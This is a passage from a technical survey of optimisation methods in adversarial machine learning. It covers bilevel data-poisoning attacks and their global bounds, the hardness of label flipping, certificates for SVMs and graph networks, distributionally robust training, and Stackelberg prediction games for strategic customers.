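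The two sides are equal only when a = 1/(1 + e^m). At m = 0, for example, the left side is 0 for a = ½ and 0.13 for a = ¼. If the left sides for all examples add up to at most zero, each of them must be zero, so every aᵢ has the right value.

The terms aᵢmᵢ are themselves products of unknowns, but taking the inner product of the optimality condition with w shows that they sum to 2λ‖w‖₂². The requirement therefore becomes a single convex constraint:

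Σ [log(1 + e^(−mᵢ)) + aᵢ log aᵢ + (1 − aᵢ) log(1 − aᵢ)] + 2λ‖w‖₂² ≤ 0.

The same identities turn the attacker's objective into a concave function of the new variables, although the clean loss is convex in w.

The optimality condition still contains the products aₖxₖ for the poisoned examples. Costa and colleagues replace each product with a vector gₖ, whose entries must lie between 0 and aₖ. The condition is then linear, and the only non-convex constraints left are

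aₖmₖ = yₖ(w·gₖ), one for each poisoned example.

Both sides are *bilinear*, meaning that they contain products of two unknowns.

A *spatial branch-and-bound* solver can handle such products. It replaces each product uv with a new variable and four linear inequalities, which gives a convex relaxation and so an upper bound on the damage. If u and v range from 0 to 1, the inequalities let the new variable take any value from 0 to 0.5 at u = v = 0.5, where the true product is 0.25. Narrowing both ranges to 0.25–0.75 narrows the allowed values to 0.1875–0.3125, so the solver tightens the bound by repeatedly splitting the ranges.

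The exact computation needs finite starting ranges, which the learner's penalty provides. Setting w = 0 gives a loss of log 2 on every example and no penalty, so with N examples in total, the loss plus penalty at the optimum is at most N log 2. This limits the length of w. It also guarantees, without running a solver, that the clean loss cannot exceed N log 2, whatever the poison.

### An hour of global search

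Costa and colleagues tested eight data sets with poison equal to 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the clean training data. Training took at most about 0.1 seconds. A local attack from five random starting points took less than a second on average on seven of them, and between 8 and 68 seconds on Spambase, a collection of emails.

The global search used the open-source solver SCIP with a one-hour limit per problem. It covered the direct single-level formulation and the conjugate one, each with a basic and an extended set of variable ranges, for a total of 128 runs. SCIP did not certify an optimum in any of them.

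The gaps below show how far the upper bound exceeds the best attack that any method found, as a percentage of that attack's clean loss. They are for 5% poison and the better set of ranges.

| Data set | Fall in accuracy, 5% poison | Fall in accuracy, 20% poison | Gap, direct | Gap, conjugate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | 0.014 | 0.099 | 227.1% | 62.0% |
| Stock market | 0.012 | 0.003 | 4.2% | 4.2% |
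| Glass | 0.015 | 0.171 | 39.2% | 9.0% |
| Colleges | 0.144 | 0.185 | 66.4% | 23.1% |
| Orange juice | 0.035 | 0.093 | 55.3% | 19.9% |
| Banknotes | 0.132 | 0.287 | 42.9% | 18.4% |
| Radar | 0.027 | 0.099 | 45.6% | 18.3% |
| Spambase | 0.260 | 0.267 | 10.0% | 6.0% |

Across all four amounts of poison, the conjugate formulation left gaps of 4.2% to 78.3%. On all 32 problems, its upper bounds were tighter than the simple bound of about N log 2, which takes one line to prove. The direct formulation never improved on that bound, even after an hour of computation. The conjugate formulation's advantage shrank as the amount of poison grew, which makes sense because each poisoned example adds bilinear terms.

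The smallest gap, for the stock-market model, is only a minor success because the model has an accuracy of just 0.512 before any attack. Its loss is already close to log 2 per example, so the simple bound is nearly tight. On the biopsy data, the best attack found has a clean loss of 45.55 and the upper bound is 73.8, or about 0.22 and 0.36 per example, so these results do not show whether a learner that can tolerate a loss of 0.3 per example is safe.

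The different formulations mostly found attacks of nearly equal strength, and the rest differed by at most about 6%. This suggests that the local attacks are close to optimal, even though this has not been proved and several methods could miss the same better attack. Costa and colleagues ran SCIP on a laptop with one thread per problem, so more computing power would probably narrow some of the gaps. A few of the bounds also depend on numerical tolerances, so they are not fully rigorous.

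Ridge regression has a simpler optimality condition, but the products remain. According to Costa and colleagues, Guedes-Ayala and others (2025) attacked ridge regression on data with both numerical and categorical features, representing each category by yes-or-no variables. They tightened the variable ranges too, but could solve only toy examples to global optimality and resorted to a heuristic.

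### Flipping labels to change one prediction

An attacker may be able to change only the labels and care about only one prediction, such as the decision on its own loan application. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) define the robustness of a training set as the smallest number of labels that must be flipped for some linear classifier to fit every label and give the target input the class the attacker wants. They prove that deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is NP-complete, meaning it is NP-hard but a proposed solution is easy to check.

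The proof encodes *vertex cover*, the problem of finding the smallest set of vertices that touches every edge of a graph. Each vertex becomes an input labeled −1, with a 1 in its own coordinate. Each edge becomes an input labeled +1, with a 1 in the coordinates of its two endpoints and in one extra coordinate. The target has a 1 only in the extra coordinate, and the attacker wants it classified as −1.

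The extra coordinate must therefore have a negative weight. The attacker can leave an edge's label unchanged only if at least one endpoint has a positive weight, which requires flipping that endpoint's label. Flipping the edge's label instead doesn't reduce the number of flips, because flipping an endpoint's label also takes one. The flipped vertices must include an endpoint of every edge, so a triangle takes two flips.

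The published proof does not account for the constant offset that these classifiers may have. A classifier with every weight equal to 2 and an offset of −3 fits all the original labels and already assigns the target to class −1, whatever the graph. The proof is sound for classifiers without an offset, and it can be repaired for the rest by adding one copy of the all-zero input, labeled +1, for each vertex, because a negative offset would then misclassify every copy.

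In practice, Gupta and colleagues compute bounds on robustness. For the lower bound, they split the training set into parts, use an integer program to find the fewest flips needed for each part, and add these numbers. Any attack on the whole set also solves the problem on each part, so the sum cannot exceed the true robustness. For the upper bound, they add many copies of the target with the desired label, train a classifier, and count the original examples it misclassifies.

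Across 15 data sets, computing each bound took less than four minutes per target on average. The average upper bound ranged from about 1% to about 32% of the training labels, and in one case flipping two labels was enough to make a linear classifier misclassify a handwritten 0 as a 4. The lower bounds were much weaker, averaging less than one flip on 11 of the data sets. On a census data set with 80,136 training examples, the lower bound averaged 87 flips and the upper bound averaged 2,542.

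### What this says about convex losses

This definition of robustness counts errors and ignores how a real learner trains. Suppose the training inputs are 1, 1, 1 and 10, all labelled +1, and the attacker wants the target x = 1 classified as −1. Any linear classifier without an offset that does this gets all four labels wrong, so the robustness is 4. Yet a learner that minimizes the hinge loss classifies the target as −1 after one label flip. If the label of the input 10 is changed to −1, the total loss is 3 max(0, 1 − w) + max(0, 1 + 10w), which is lowest at w = −0.1.

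The error can also be in the opposite direction. When Gupta and colleagues flipped the labels that gave their upper bound and retrained, the target received the desired class in 17% to 100% of cases, depending on the data set. So their lower bound does not certify a support vector machine, and their theorem does not by itself show that poisoning a learner with a convex loss is hard.

*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) cites a 1985 result by Jeroslow that bilevel problems are NP-hard even when both levels are linear. That result is about bilevel problems in general, so poisoning could be an easier special case.

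For ridge regression on labels of +1 and −1, how hard it is to compute the best label-flipping attack depends on the attacker's goal. It is easy when the goal is to change the prediction on a chosen target. That prediction is a sum Σ cᵢyᵢ, where the numbers cᵢ depend only on the inputs, so an attacker who wants to lower it can sort the labels by cᵢyᵢ and flip those with the largest values.

Maximising the total clean loss by flipping labels is NP-hard for the same learner, by a reduction from MAX-CUT. The reduction gives each of n vertices an input xᵢ and includes it twice, with labels +1 and −1. After the attack, the two labels have a sum sᵢ of −2, 0 or 2. The terms of the clean loss that are linear in the learned weights w cancel, leaving 2n + 2 Σ (w·xᵢ)². Because w is linear in s, this is a convex quadratic in s, and it reaches its maximum with every sᵢ equal to 2 or −2. The inputs can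 be chosen so that the quadratic is as close as necessary to a constant plus a positive multiple of the sum of (sᵢ − sⱼ)² over the edges. That sum is largest when the signs of the sᵢ split the vertices into a maximum cut. The reduction does not cover the hinge or logistic loss, or attacks on features.

### Exact certificates against flipped labels

Label flipping suits integer programming particularly well. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) computes exact certificates for support vector machines with any kernel and no offset. It starts from the dual form of training, which gives each of the m training examples a weight αᵢ between 0 and a constant C. The prediction on a test input t is the sign of Σ yᵢαᵢQ(t, xᵢ), where Q is the kernel.

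The dual problem is convex for every choice of labels, so the KKT conditions can again replace training. They contain products of labels and weights, but a label ỹ can only be 1 or −1. For z = αỹ, the linear inequalities

−α ≤ z ≤ α and α − C(1 − ỹ) ≤ z ≤ C(1 + ỹ) − α

force z to equal α when ỹ = 1 and −α when ỹ = −1. There is no relaxation error, unlike in the logistic-regression problem, where both factors vary continuously. The remaining non-linear KKT conditions are either-or statements, such as "αᵢ is zero or its multiplier is zero", which further yes-or-no variables can express.

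The result is a *mixed-integer linear program*, which has linear constraints and some variables restricted to whole numbers. It minimizes the new score multiplied by the sign of the original prediction. If the minimum is positive, no permitted set of flips can change the prediction. For m labelled examples, the program has 3m yes-or-no variables and about m² products, so 100 examples require 300 variables and about 10,000 products. Sabanayagam and colleagues therefore apply it to graphs, such as citation networks, where a learner typically has labels for only a few nodes.

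Certifying each test input separately can overstate the total damage, because the attacker has to choose one set of flips for all of them. A second program therefore finds the largest number of test predictions that a single set of flips can spoil. In the Karate Club, a small social network, one flip reduced accuracy by 50% for a standard graph neural network, which combines information from neighbouring nodes. On all the data sets, most network designs also had a range of intermediate budgets over which extra flips did little damage.

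These results apply to neural networks through a kernel that describes the training of infinitely wide networks. For a network of finite width, the certificate holds only with high probability, and only if the network is wide enough. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) also covers ensembles whose members are trained on separate parts of the data.

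When the attacker changes features instead of labels, the kernel values change too. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* bounds each kernel value and again solves a mixed-integer program. That program is a relaxation, so its certificates are not exact.

### Aiming for a chosen model

The attacker's problem becomes much easier once the attacker has chosen a target model for the learner to end up with. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, use online convex optimisation to add poisoned examples one at a time until the learner's model is close to the target. For convex learners, they prove that the distance to the target shrinks in proportion to 1/√q after q poisoned examples, if the target is attainable. Halving the distance can therefore take four times as many poisoned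 examples.

They also give a lower bound on the amount of poison needed, which can be derived by comparing total losses. Suppose 1,000 clean examples each have the hinge loss max(0, 1 − w), and the attacker wants the learner to choose w = 0. The clean loss is 1,000 at w = 0 and zero at w = 1, so the poison's total loss must be at least 1,000 higher at w = 1 than at w = 0. If a filter limits inputs to |x| ≤ 11, each poisoned example can contribute at most 11 to this difference, so the attacker needs at least 91.

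Such a calculation can rule out one harmful model for a given budget, but the learner would have to repeat it for every model it wants to avoid. Costa and colleagues point out that the convergence guarantee is similarly limited, because it only covers reaching a given target as the budget grows. An attacker with a fixed budget still has to solve the bilevel problem to find the most harmful model it can reach.

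## Worst cases over data distributions

An attacker who changes the population of inputs that a finished model will meet does not have to work through the training algorithm, as a poisoning attacker does. *Distributionally robust optimisation* studies learners who prepare for such an attacker. The attack set is now a set of probability distributions, and the learner chooses θ to minimise

max over Q in the attack set of E_Q[ℓ(θ; z)],

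where z = (x, y) is a labelled example and E_Q is the average when examples follow the distribution Q.

As before, the robust loss is convex in θ if ℓ is, and the average loss is linear in the attacker's probabilities. But when inputs are real-valued, the attacker must choose infinitely many probabilities. In their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) identify the attacker's problem as what distinguishes the field from other kinds of optimisation under uncertainty. Whether that problem reduces to a finite one depends on the loss, the distance between distributions used to define the attack set, and the *support*, the set of inputs that can occur.

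### Changing the weights of existing examples

Suppose the attacker can change only how common each of the n training examples is, as when a campaign doubles the share of one kind of spam, and so chooses n weights. With θ fixed, the loss of each example is a constant, so the attack problem is convex for every loss and every model, including a neural network.

One attack set of this kind lets the attacker multiply each example's weight by at most 1/β. The worst case is the average loss over the worst fraction β of the data, known as the *conditional value-at-risk*. If four examples have losses 0, 1, 2 and 5, their average is 2. With β = ½, the attacker can double the weights of the two largest losses and drop the other two, which raises the average to 3.5. The same number comes from a minimisation over a single variable τ:

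min over τ of τ + (1/β) × mean of max(ℓᵢ − τ, 0).

Every τ gives an upper bound on the worst case, and in the example any τ from 1 to 2 gives exactly 3.5. If the loss is convex in θ, the expression is jointly convex in θ and τ, so the learner trains with one extra variable.

An *f-divergence* limits the weights more smoothly. If qᵢ is the new weight of example i, the attack set requires the mean of f(nqᵢ) to be at most ρ, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The worst case is the minimum, over λ ≥ 0 and η, of

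λρ + η + λ × mean of f*((ℓᵢ − η)/λ),

where f*(s) is the largest value of st − f(t) over t ≥ 0. This takes two extra variables, however many examples there are. With f(t) = (t − 1)² and a small enough ρ, the formula simplifies to the mean loss plus √(ρ × variance of the losses). The four losses above have variance 3.5, so ρ = 0.25 gives a worst case of about 2.94.

Guarding against reweighting of the training data does not help a learner who minimises the 0-1 loss. The worst-case error rate depends only on the ordinary error rate and never falls when that rate rises, so a classifier with the fewest training errors is also optimal against the attack. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2022), in *Adversarial classification via distributional robustness with Wasserstein ambiguity*, attribute this observation to Hu and colleagues. Reweighting also cannot add messages that are not already in the training data,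 which is a serious omission if spammers invent new wordings.

### Moving the examples

The *Wasserstein distance* between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. The attack set now contains every distribution within Wasserstein distance ρ of the training data. The attacker can therefore move the data by at most ρ on average, but can move some examples much further than others, and can split an example and move only part of its weight. Suppose for now that the labels cannot change.

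To turn this into a finite problem, put a price λ ≥ 0 on each unit of movement. For any permitted attack, the average loss equals the average of (loss − λ × movement) plus λ times the average movement. The first part is no larger than if the attacker could choose the best destination for each example separately, and the second is at most λρ. The worst case is therefore at most

λρ + mean over i of max over z of [ℓ(θ; z) − λ‖z − zᵢ‖].

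Under mild continuity conditions, the best λ makes this bound exact. The attacker's single problem over distributions has become n problems over points, linked only by λ. The expression is also convex in θ and λ together, so the learner can minimise over both at once.

The bound reduces to the mean loss plus a simple penalty if the support is the whole space and the loss is convex in the input. Let L be the loss's *Lipschitz constant*, the fastest rate at which it can change per unit of distance. If λ is at least L, moving a point never raises the loss by more than λ times the distance moved, so each inner maximum is the ordinary loss at zᵢ. If λ is below L, the convex loss eventually rises faster than λ in some direction and keeps doing so, which makes the inner maximum infinite. The best λ is therefore L, and the worst case is the mean loss plus ρL.

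For a linear model with the hinge or logistic loss, L is the dual norm of the weights. The robust loss is then

mean loss + ρ‖w‖*,

as Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2017) show in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*. Unlike the per-example formula, this puts the norm outside the loss.

In the earlier example, with w = (3, −4), x = (1, 0) and y = 1, give both attackers an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. An attacker who must move the whole example cannot raise the hinge loss above zero. An attacker who can move 1% of the probability mass a distance of 10 lowers the margin of that part from 3 to −67, for an average loss of 0.68. Moving 0.1% a distance of 100 raises the average loss to 0.698. The limit is ρ‖w‖* = 0.7, which no distribution attains. The penalty is exact, but it protects against cases where a tiny fraction of the inputs moves implausibly far.

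Because the attacker can split examples, the penalty also stays exact when the classes are separable. That isn't true of the shared-budget problem of Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, where the attacker moves whole examples. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues prove that the distributional worst case is at least as large as the shared-budget one, and that the two are equal if, for every w, some training example lies where the loss has its steepest slope. When this condition fails, they know of no generally efficient method for the shared-budget problem, whereas the distributional problem remains easy to solve. The logistic loss never meets the condition, because it approaches its steepest slope only as the margin goes to minus infinity.

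### Labels, other losses and the radius

The penalty form assumes that changing a label is infinitely expensive. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues consider that assumption untenable in most applications, because it treats every recorded label as correct. If flipping a label costs κ, the learner instead minimises

λρ + mean of max(L(mᵢ), L(−mᵢ) − κλ) subject to λ ≥ ‖w‖*,

where L(m) is now the hinge or logistic loss at margin m. This is still a convex program, with one variable more than ordinary training.

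The squared loss has no finite Lipschitz constant. Moving a fraction q over a distance ρ/q adds an amount of order ρ²/q, so the worst case over the whole space is infinite. The learner can fix this by limiting the average *squared* movement to ρ². The residuals can then change by at most ρ‖w‖* in root mean square, and the attacker does best to change each in proportion to its size. The worst case is

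(√(mean squared residual) + ρ‖w‖*)²,

which for ℓ2 distances is El Ghaoui and Lebret's robust least squares in another form.

With several outputs, a formula that looks closed-form may be hard to compute. If the loss is the ℓq norm of Wx − y and the attacker measures movement in ℓp, the Lipschitz constant is the operator norm ‖W‖p→q, which is NP-hard to compute for some choices of p and q. For cross-entropy, the Lipschitz constant is the largest ‖wᵧ − wⱼ‖* over the labels y in the data and the other classes j, so computing the distributional worst case takes one norm per pair of classes. This is easier than computing the per-example ℓ∞ attack on the same loss, because when the attacker can move a small amount of probability arbitrarily far, only the steepest slope of the loss matters.

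The two kinds of distributional attack can also be combined. Kuhn and colleagues show that if the learner measures only the worst fraction β of losses after the movement, the conditional value-at-risk rises by ρL/β. For the worst tenth, the penalty is therefore ten times the usual one.

The robust loss bounds the future loss if the attack set contains the true distribution of future data, but this requires a large radius. According to a result that Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues cite, the distance between N training examples with d features and the true distribution shrinks like N^(−1/(d + 1)). With ten features, halving the radius takes about 2,048 times as much data. They also cite work by Blanchet and colleagues in which a radius of order 1/√N is asymptotically optimal, although the resulting set is too small to contain the true distribution reliably.

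### Inputs with limits

Pixel intensities and word frequencies have known ranges, so the attacker cannot move examples arbitrarily far. Suppose both inputs in the example must lie between −1 and 1. The attacker then does best by moving 10% of the weight from (1, 0) to (0, 1), where the margin is −4 and the hinge loss is 5. These limits reduce the worst-case loss from 0.7 to 0.5.

The learner can compute such worst cases for the hinge loss because it is the larger of two linear functions of the input. More generally, suppose the loss is the maximum of J functions, each concave in the input, and the support is convex. As with the multiclass hinge loss, the attacker can fix one of the J pieces and then find the best destination for an example under that piece. The second step maximises a concave function minus λ times a norm, and this difference is also concave, so every local maximum is global.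 There are nJ such problems, one for each example and piece. For a piecewise linear loss such as the hinge, the learner can replace each problem with its dual, as Globerson and Roweis did for deleted features, and so combine them all with its own minimisation.

*Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) showed that many Wasserstein problems become finite convex programs, often linear ones. Earlier methods relied on global optimisation, which quickly became impractical. The programs also produce a worst-case distribution, which the learner can use for stress tests. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues show that, for the losses of linear regression, this distribution splits each example into at most J parts.

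The logistic loss is a maximum of infinitely many linear functions, so the argument does not apply to it. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues describe robust logistic regression on a bounded support as intractable, but add that a decomposition algorithm by Luo and Mehrotra can handle it. For a linear model, "intractable" seems too strong. The loss depends on the input only through the score, so the attacker can compute the least movement that reaches each score and then search over scores. On a box with ℓ∞ distance, that least movement is piecewise linear in the score. The loss minus λ times the movement is therefore convex on each piece and largest at an endpoint, so the attacker has to check at most d + 1 candidates for d features.

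When a convex loss depends on the input in more complicated ways, the worst case on a box can be computationally hard to find. If the budget is at least the box's diameter, the attack set contains every distribution on the box, and the worst case is the largest loss at any point. For the filter with weights for pairs of words, finding that point includes MAX-CUT as a special case.

### When the attacker must preserve the moments

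The oldest attack sets fix only a few averages. Kuhn and colleagues trace the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a seller should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. With many input variables, the attack set contains every distribution with a given mean vector and second moments, which are the averages of the products xᵢxⱼ.

The average of any quadratic function of the input is then the same for every distribution in the set. If a quadratic function lies above the loss on the whole support, its average is an upper bound on the worst-case average loss. Under a regularity condition, the smallest such bound equals the worst case. When the loss is a maximum of quadratics and the support is an ellipsoid or the whole space, the S-lemma converts the requirement that the quadratic lie above the loss into semidefinite constraints.

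The quadratics need not be convex or concave, so the result covers the hinge loss of the filter with pair weights if the support is an ellipsoid instead of a box. But very different distributions can share the same moments, so the attack set always contains implausible distributions and doesn't shrink to the true one as data accumulate.

### A high price for movement

So far the loss has needed a special form in the input. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, need only smoothness. They charge for squared movement and fix the price γ in advance, so for each example the attacker maximises

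ℓ(θ; z) − (γ/2)‖z − zᵢ‖₂².

Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes by at most L per unit of distance (L now limits curvature instead of slope). The loss then curves upwards at a rate of at most L, and subtracting the penalty adds downward curvature at rate γ. If γ > L, the loss minus the penalty is *strongly concave*: it curves downwards at a rate of at least γ − L in every direction. It therefore has a single maximum, which gradient steps approach at a geometric rate.

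The loss (δ + 0.1)² on the interval from −1 to 1, which earlier trapped local search at −1, has L = 2. With γ = 3 and a starting point of 0, the attacker maximises (δ + 0.1)² − 1.5δ². This objective has its only maximum at δ = 0.2, where the loss is 0.09 and the movement cost is ½ × 0.2² = 0.02. By duality, no distribution within a movement cost of 0.02 of the starting point has an average loss above 3 × 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.09. This bound equals the loss at δ = 0.2, so the certificate is exact at this radius. For other radii, γ = 3 still gives a valid bound, but it may be loose.

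In exchange, the learner can no longer choose the radius, because the penalty γ determines how far each example moves. The attacker stops where the slope of the loss equals γ times the distance moved. If the slope is at most G, no example moves further than G/γ, which is less than G/L because γ exceeds L. Protecting against larger movements requires a smaller γ, but the guarantee no longer holds if γ falls below L.

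If the loss is also convex in θ, training approaches the global optimum at the usual 1/√T rate. For a neural network, Sinha and colleagues prove convergence only to a stationary point. Their guarantee does not cover networks with the activation max(0, z), because its slope jumps at zero, so they recommend smooth activations. They offer only a heuristic for the squared ℓ∞ penalty, because subtracting it does not add downward curvature in every direction.

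On handwritten digits, every method compared reached at least 99% accuracy without an attack. At the penalty on perturbations used in the main experiment, the attack problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. When the penalty was halved, strong concavity failed for more than 10% of them. The proposed method matched or outperformed other forms of adversarial training against small attacks, including ℓ∞ attacks, but did worse against large ones. It took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training.

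Sinha and colleagues plot the certificate against the worst loss on test data, and the certificate is almost tight near the radius reached in training. The plots leave out the statistical error term, which they concede may be too large for security-critical use. The learner can avoid that term by computing the bound on a set of test examples, but the bound then covers only shifts from those examples.

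They also trained a controller to balance a pole on a cart for up to 400 steps, with an adversary perturbing the simulated state. With a heavier pole, this controller lasted 334 steps on average, compared with 150 for one trained ordinarily. Under stronger gravity, the averages were 399 and 190. These tests measured robustness to changes in physics but did not certify it.

### The 0-1 loss

An attacker who wants to cause errors rather than increase the hinge loss gains nothing by moving an example past the decision boundary. The best attack moves the closest examples just to the boundary, where Ho-Nguyen and Wright count them as errors, until the budget runs out. Suppose four equally weighted examples are at distances 0, 1, 2 and 5 from the boundary, and the average movement is at most 0.5, for a total of 2. The first example is already an error, moving the second uses 1, and the remaining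 1 is enough to move half of the third example's weight. The worst-case error rate is 2.5/4, or 62.5%.

For a linear classifier, the distance is the margin divided by the dual norm of the weights, so sorting solves the attack problem. Training is harder. Ho-Nguyen and Wright use duality to show that it amounts to minimising

ρ‖w‖* + mean of min(1, max(0, 1 − mᵢ)).

The second term is the average *ramp loss*, a non-convex loss that equals the hinge loss for margins above 0 and 1 for margins below 0.

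When the radius is small enough, the solution is the classifier with the largest margin on the correctly classified examples, among those with the fewest training errors. For n equally weighted examples, the radius must be below 1/n times that margin. Finding a linear classifier with the fewest training errors is NP-hard, so this training problem is too. At larger radii, the learner maximises the average distance to the boundary over the examples closest to it, whose share of the data equals the optimal worst-case error rate.

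A mixed-integer solver can find the global optimum on small data sets. Ho-Nguyen and Wright instead smooth the ramp loss and use ordinary descent methods, which appeared to reach the global minimum in their experiments on synthetic data. They prove that the global minimum is the only stationary point for a narrow class of spherically symmetric distributions. The method also handled mislabelled points better than the hinge loss did.

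### Which combinations are tractable

In the table, "distance" means a Wasserstein attack set with a transport cost proportional to the distance moved. Training also requires a loss that is convex in θ, except where otherwise stated in the last column.

| Loss | Attack set | Support | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Reweighting | Training examples | Convex, with one or two extra variables |
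| Hinge or logistic, linear model | Distance | Whole space | Mean loss plus ρ‖w‖* |
| Cross-entropy, linear model | Distance | Whole space | Mean loss plus ρ times the largest dual norm over pairs of classes |
| ℓq norm of several residuals | Distance | Whole space | Mean loss plus ρ times an operator norm, which can be NP-hard |
| Hinge, linear model | Distance | Convex set | Finite convex program |
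| Logistic, linear model | Distance | Box | Search over scores for each example |
| General convex function of the input | Distance | Box | NP-hard |
| Maximum of quadratics | Fixed mean and second moments | Ellipsoid or whole space | Semidefinite program |
| Smooth in the input | Squared ℓ2 distance at a price γ > L | Convex set | Strongly concave attack; only a stationary point if the loss is not convex in θ |
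| 0-1, linear model | Distance | Whole space | Sorting finds the attack; training is NP-hard |

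## Attackers with objectives of their own

A health insurer predicts each customer's medical costs from a form the customer fills in. Customers want a low prediction because it means a low premium, so they may distort their answers. They don't care how large the insurer's error is.

The convexity proof for the robust loss therefore doesn't apply. The insurer's loss is ℓ(θ; x̂(θ), y), where x̂(θ) is the form the customer submits in response to θ. Because the form changes with θ, this loss can be non-convex even if ℓ is convex in θ for every fixed form.

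The learner can restore convexity by assuming that the customer's only aim is to maximize the learner's loss. If the attack set contains every response customers would make, the robust loss is an upper bound on the true loss. But the set also contains changes no customer would make, such as inventing illnesses. In *Optimal Learning from Verified Training Data*, Bishop, Tran-Thanh and Gerding (2020) consider the worst case too pessimistic for many applications and model the customer's aim directly.

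### A game with squared losses

In this model, the insurer trains a linear predictor w on forms that it has verified, and customers alter later forms once they know w. A customer with true features x wants the prediction z and chooses x̂ to minimise

(w·x̂ − z)² + γ‖x̂ − x‖₂²,

where γ > 0 sets the cost of changing the form. A change perpendicular to w costs something and leaves the prediction as it was, so the customer chooses x̂ = x + tw for some number t. Setting the derivative with respect to t to zero gives t = (z − w·x)/(γ + ‖w‖₂²), and the prediction becomes

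(γ w·x + ‖w‖₂² z)/(γ + ‖w‖₂²).

This is a weighted average of the honest prediction and the one the customer wants. Larger weights in w move the average closer to z, because each unit of change in the form then shifts the prediction more.

The insurer minimises the sum of the squared differences between these predictions and the true costs y. The predictions stay bounded however large w becomes, so the loss does too. A convex function on the whole space can be bounded only if it is constant, so the insurer's loss is convex only in trivial cases.

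Suppose the form has one feature x, which equals the true cost y, every customer wants z = 0, and γ = 4.5. For a customer with x = 1, the prediction is 4.5w/(4.5 + w²). The customer reports 2/3 at w = 1.5 and 1/3 at w = 3, and in both cases the insurer correctly predicts 1. Halfway between, at w = 2.25, the prediction is about 1.06, so the loss has two separate minima. A local search that moves downhill from w = −3 misses both, because the loss falls from 4 towards 1 as w goes to minus infinity.

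In the same example, an insurer who plans for the worst case overestimates the loss and chooses a worse w. If the opponent can move x by up to 1/3 in either direction, the robust loss is (|1 − w| + |w|/3)², which has its minimum of 0.11 at w = 1. The customer's actual response to w = 1 causes a loss of only 0.03, and an insurer who anticipates the response can reduce the loss to zero by choosing w = 1.5.

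### The hidden convexity

The least-squares game can still be solved to global optimality. Let α = ‖w‖₂²/γ, let X have the true forms as its rows, and let y and z now be the vectors of true costs and desired predictions. The insurer's loss is then

‖αz + Xw − (1 + α)y‖₂² / (1 + α)².

The numerator, the denominator and the constraint ‖w‖₂² = γα are all quadratic in (w, α).

Bishop and colleagues guess a value q for the lowest possible loss. The guess is too high exactly when the numerator minus q(1 + α)² is negative at some permitted point. Checking this means minimising a non-convex quadratic subject to one quadratic equation, and a version of the S-lemma for equations converts this problem exactly into a semidefinite program. The algorithm repeatedly halves the range of possible values, which initially runs from 0 to ‖y‖₂², the loss at w = 0. If ‖y‖₂² is 1,000 and the insurer wants an accuracy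 of 0.001, the guarantee requires solving 21 semidefinite programs.

In *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) noticed that q enters the semidefinite constraint linearly. The solver can therefore treat q as a variable and maximise it directly. This replaces the search with one semidefinite program, which an eigenvalue decomposition then reduces to a second-order cone program. Eliminating the other variables leaves a concave function of a single number, much as the S-lemma did for the ℓ2 attack on several outputs.

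A year later, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, removed the division altogether by changing variables to

w̃ = 2w/(√γ(1 + α)) and α̃ = (α − 1)/(α + 1).

These satisfy ‖w̃‖₂² + α̃² = 1, so each w corresponds to a point on a sphere, and the loss becomes an ordinary squared error:

‖½α̃z + ½√γ Xw̃ − (y − ½z)‖₂².

The point w = 0 maps to the bottom of the sphere, and infinitely large weights in every direction map to the top. In the one-feature example, the sphere is a circle, and a search that starts at w = −3 now passes over the top and comes down the other side to w = 3, where the loss is zero.

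If the top of the sphere is the only optimum, no finite w is optimal. This happens, for example, when every customer wants an accurate prediction (z = y) but no w fits the data exactly. The insurer can then keep reducing its loss by increasing the weights, because larger weights let customers correct its errors with smaller changes to their data.

A sphere is not convex, and the squared error can have local minima on it that are not global. But the problem is closely related to the trust region subproblem, and similar fast algorithms solve it. Their running time is, up to logarithmic factors, proportional to N/√ε, where N is the number of non-zero entries in the data and ε is the accuracy.

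The times below are in seconds. The cone program's times include the eigenvalue decomposition. The first row comes from the 2021 paper and the others from the 2022 paper.

| Examples × features | Repeated semidefinite programs | One semidefinite program | Cone program | Sphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 2,000, dense | 7,496 | 178 | 0.78 | – |
| 5,000 × 10,000, dense | – | – | 95 | 1.6 |
| 15,000 × 30,000, sparse | – | – | 991 | 0.04 |

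The 2021 paper reports a speed-up of 20,217 times for the problem in the first row, but that figure excludes the time for the decomposition, which took slightly longer than the cone program. Including that time reduces the speed-up to about 9,700 times. The gain from the sphere depends heavily on the data. It was nearly 27,000 times on the sparse problem, whose examples have three non-zero features on average, but between 11 and 68 times on dense problems.

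In *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*, Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose a simpler solver for the sphere problem. It alternates between solving a linear system, whose matrix it factorises only once, and projecting the result onto the sphere. On a sparse problem of the size in the last row, they report 0.68 seconds for their solver and 1.35 seconds for the 2022 method. The 2022 paper reported 0.04 seconds for that method on a different computer, so it isn't clear how much faster the new solver is.

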